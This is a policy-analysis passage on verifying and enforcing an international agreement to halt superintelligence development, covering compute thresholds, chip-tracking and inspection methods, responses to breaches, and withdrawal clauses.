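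The most detailed draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow.

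We can roughly estimate the task inspectors would face by assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in training.

| Chips working together | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Share of a month's work that would be enough for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | None, since a month is too short |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1% |

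To rule out a secret training run, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of each month's work in a data centre with 10,000 chips, and more than 99% in one with 100,000. A hundred small clusters working together could also reach the limit in 18 days if they lost no efficiency. They would cost about $50 million, which is very little for a major government.

### What outsiders could detect

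Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check that the work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that it isn't doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They describe six methods, each of which might eventually be enough on its own.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they ran | Suppliers could tamper with chips, and older ones may need replacing |
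| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a chip's activity with the declared work | Needs a secure facility that both sides trust, to rerun some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
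| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Governments could start on the last three with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them.

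In the meantime, inspectors could use simpler methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Servers around the world could also check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

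Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea for known data centres is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link can carry the text a finished model writes, but not the much larger amount of data chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing anyone's code.

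None of these methods deals well with better algorithms. If training became six times as efficient every year, after two years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what had once taken 36 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This seems to be the weakest part of their plan, because a few researchers can work on a good idea without a data centre, and even the vast Soviet biological weapons programme went years without an important defector.

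Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists cited by Katzke and Futerman, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often exposes military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that run military systems away from those that train large models, so that inspectors could check the training chips without seeing the military ones. They also think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. That is true of today's projects, but nobody is trying to hide them. A government breaking an agreement would have good reason to spread the work over many smaller sites, which Katzke and Futerman concede would make control harder if it became feasible.

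*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to reduce monitoring by having governments build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would violate a chosen treaty. This might work for an agent that trades goods or operates a weapon. But a rival would still have to check that the agents in use were the ones built to refuse, which is much the same problem as checking that a country has submitted the right model for testing.

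### What would follow a breach

Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and visa bans as responses, with action to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. These would probably work against a small country but are much less convincing against the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of the agreement's executive council. If China caught the United States cheating, it could hardly expect the council to act, and the United States could veto any action by the UN Security Council. China's main remedy would be to resume development, which is roughly how the INF Treaty ended.

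Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others for a long time, and Finke admits that advanced AI might make such trade less important.

A stronger remedy would be to give each side a key to the other's chips, so that either could stop the other's AI development by withholding the key. This would remove the gain from cheating, but it would also let one country cripple another's economy in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve withholding a key, which reduces that danger but brings back the risk of a veto.

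Inspectors will often have suspicions but no proof. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make obstructing them a violation, so that other members wouldn't have to prove what a country was hiding. That would help a good deal, since everyone can see when a government turns inspectors away.

### Whether shared danger is enough

Katzke and Futerman believe that a treaty against superintelligence would need little enforcement, because a race to build it would endanger everyone. They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

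Katzke and Futerman expect states to comply partly because trying to build superintelligence might provoke a war, and they say that the prospect of one "may be enforcement enough". That prospect is itself an extreme sanction, so their position is closer to Yudkowsky's than it looks. Yudkowsky would announce the threat in advance, while they would leave each government to guess whether its rivals meant it. An agreed series of smaller penalties seems safer than either approach.

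Their own example also shows how much depends on verification. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Holding back would become the better choice only if verification brought the chance of China building it below 10%. Restraint also depends on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence is. If American leaders thought the chance of losing control was only 2%, verification would have to bring the chance of China building it below 2%, which might be impossible.

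Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic. They expect some states to see an advantage in cheating, and design their methods for well-funded governments that are trying to evade them. The record so far supports them. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes the G7's leaders, including Trump, as united in wanting to stop China from winning the race in AI and quantum computing. Leaders who talk about winning a race don't yet regard it as suicidal. Baker and colleagues think this attitude could change quickly after a terrorist attack or a near miss involving AI, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

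### How an agreement would end

Governments will be reluctant to join an agreement they can't leave, but one they can leave easily gives the other members little assurance. Finke examined eight sets of arms control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them specifies when the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end for everyone. They mainly set out how a single dissatisfied member can withdraw.

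An AI agreement would need both kinds of exit, since most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe. Finke writes that a fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race. A panel of experts could decide instead, but governments might not accept its judgement on such an important question. He recommends combining the two, with limits that hold for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them.

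Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly started to build one, members would have time to respond. The period is shorter than in the ABM Treaty and in most of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

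Four months may be enough to deal with an outsider that must first build a data centre. But a member that gives notice would probably already have data centres. It could prepare a training run during the notice period and pass the old limit within days of leaving, so the other members would have to use those four months to get ready themselves.
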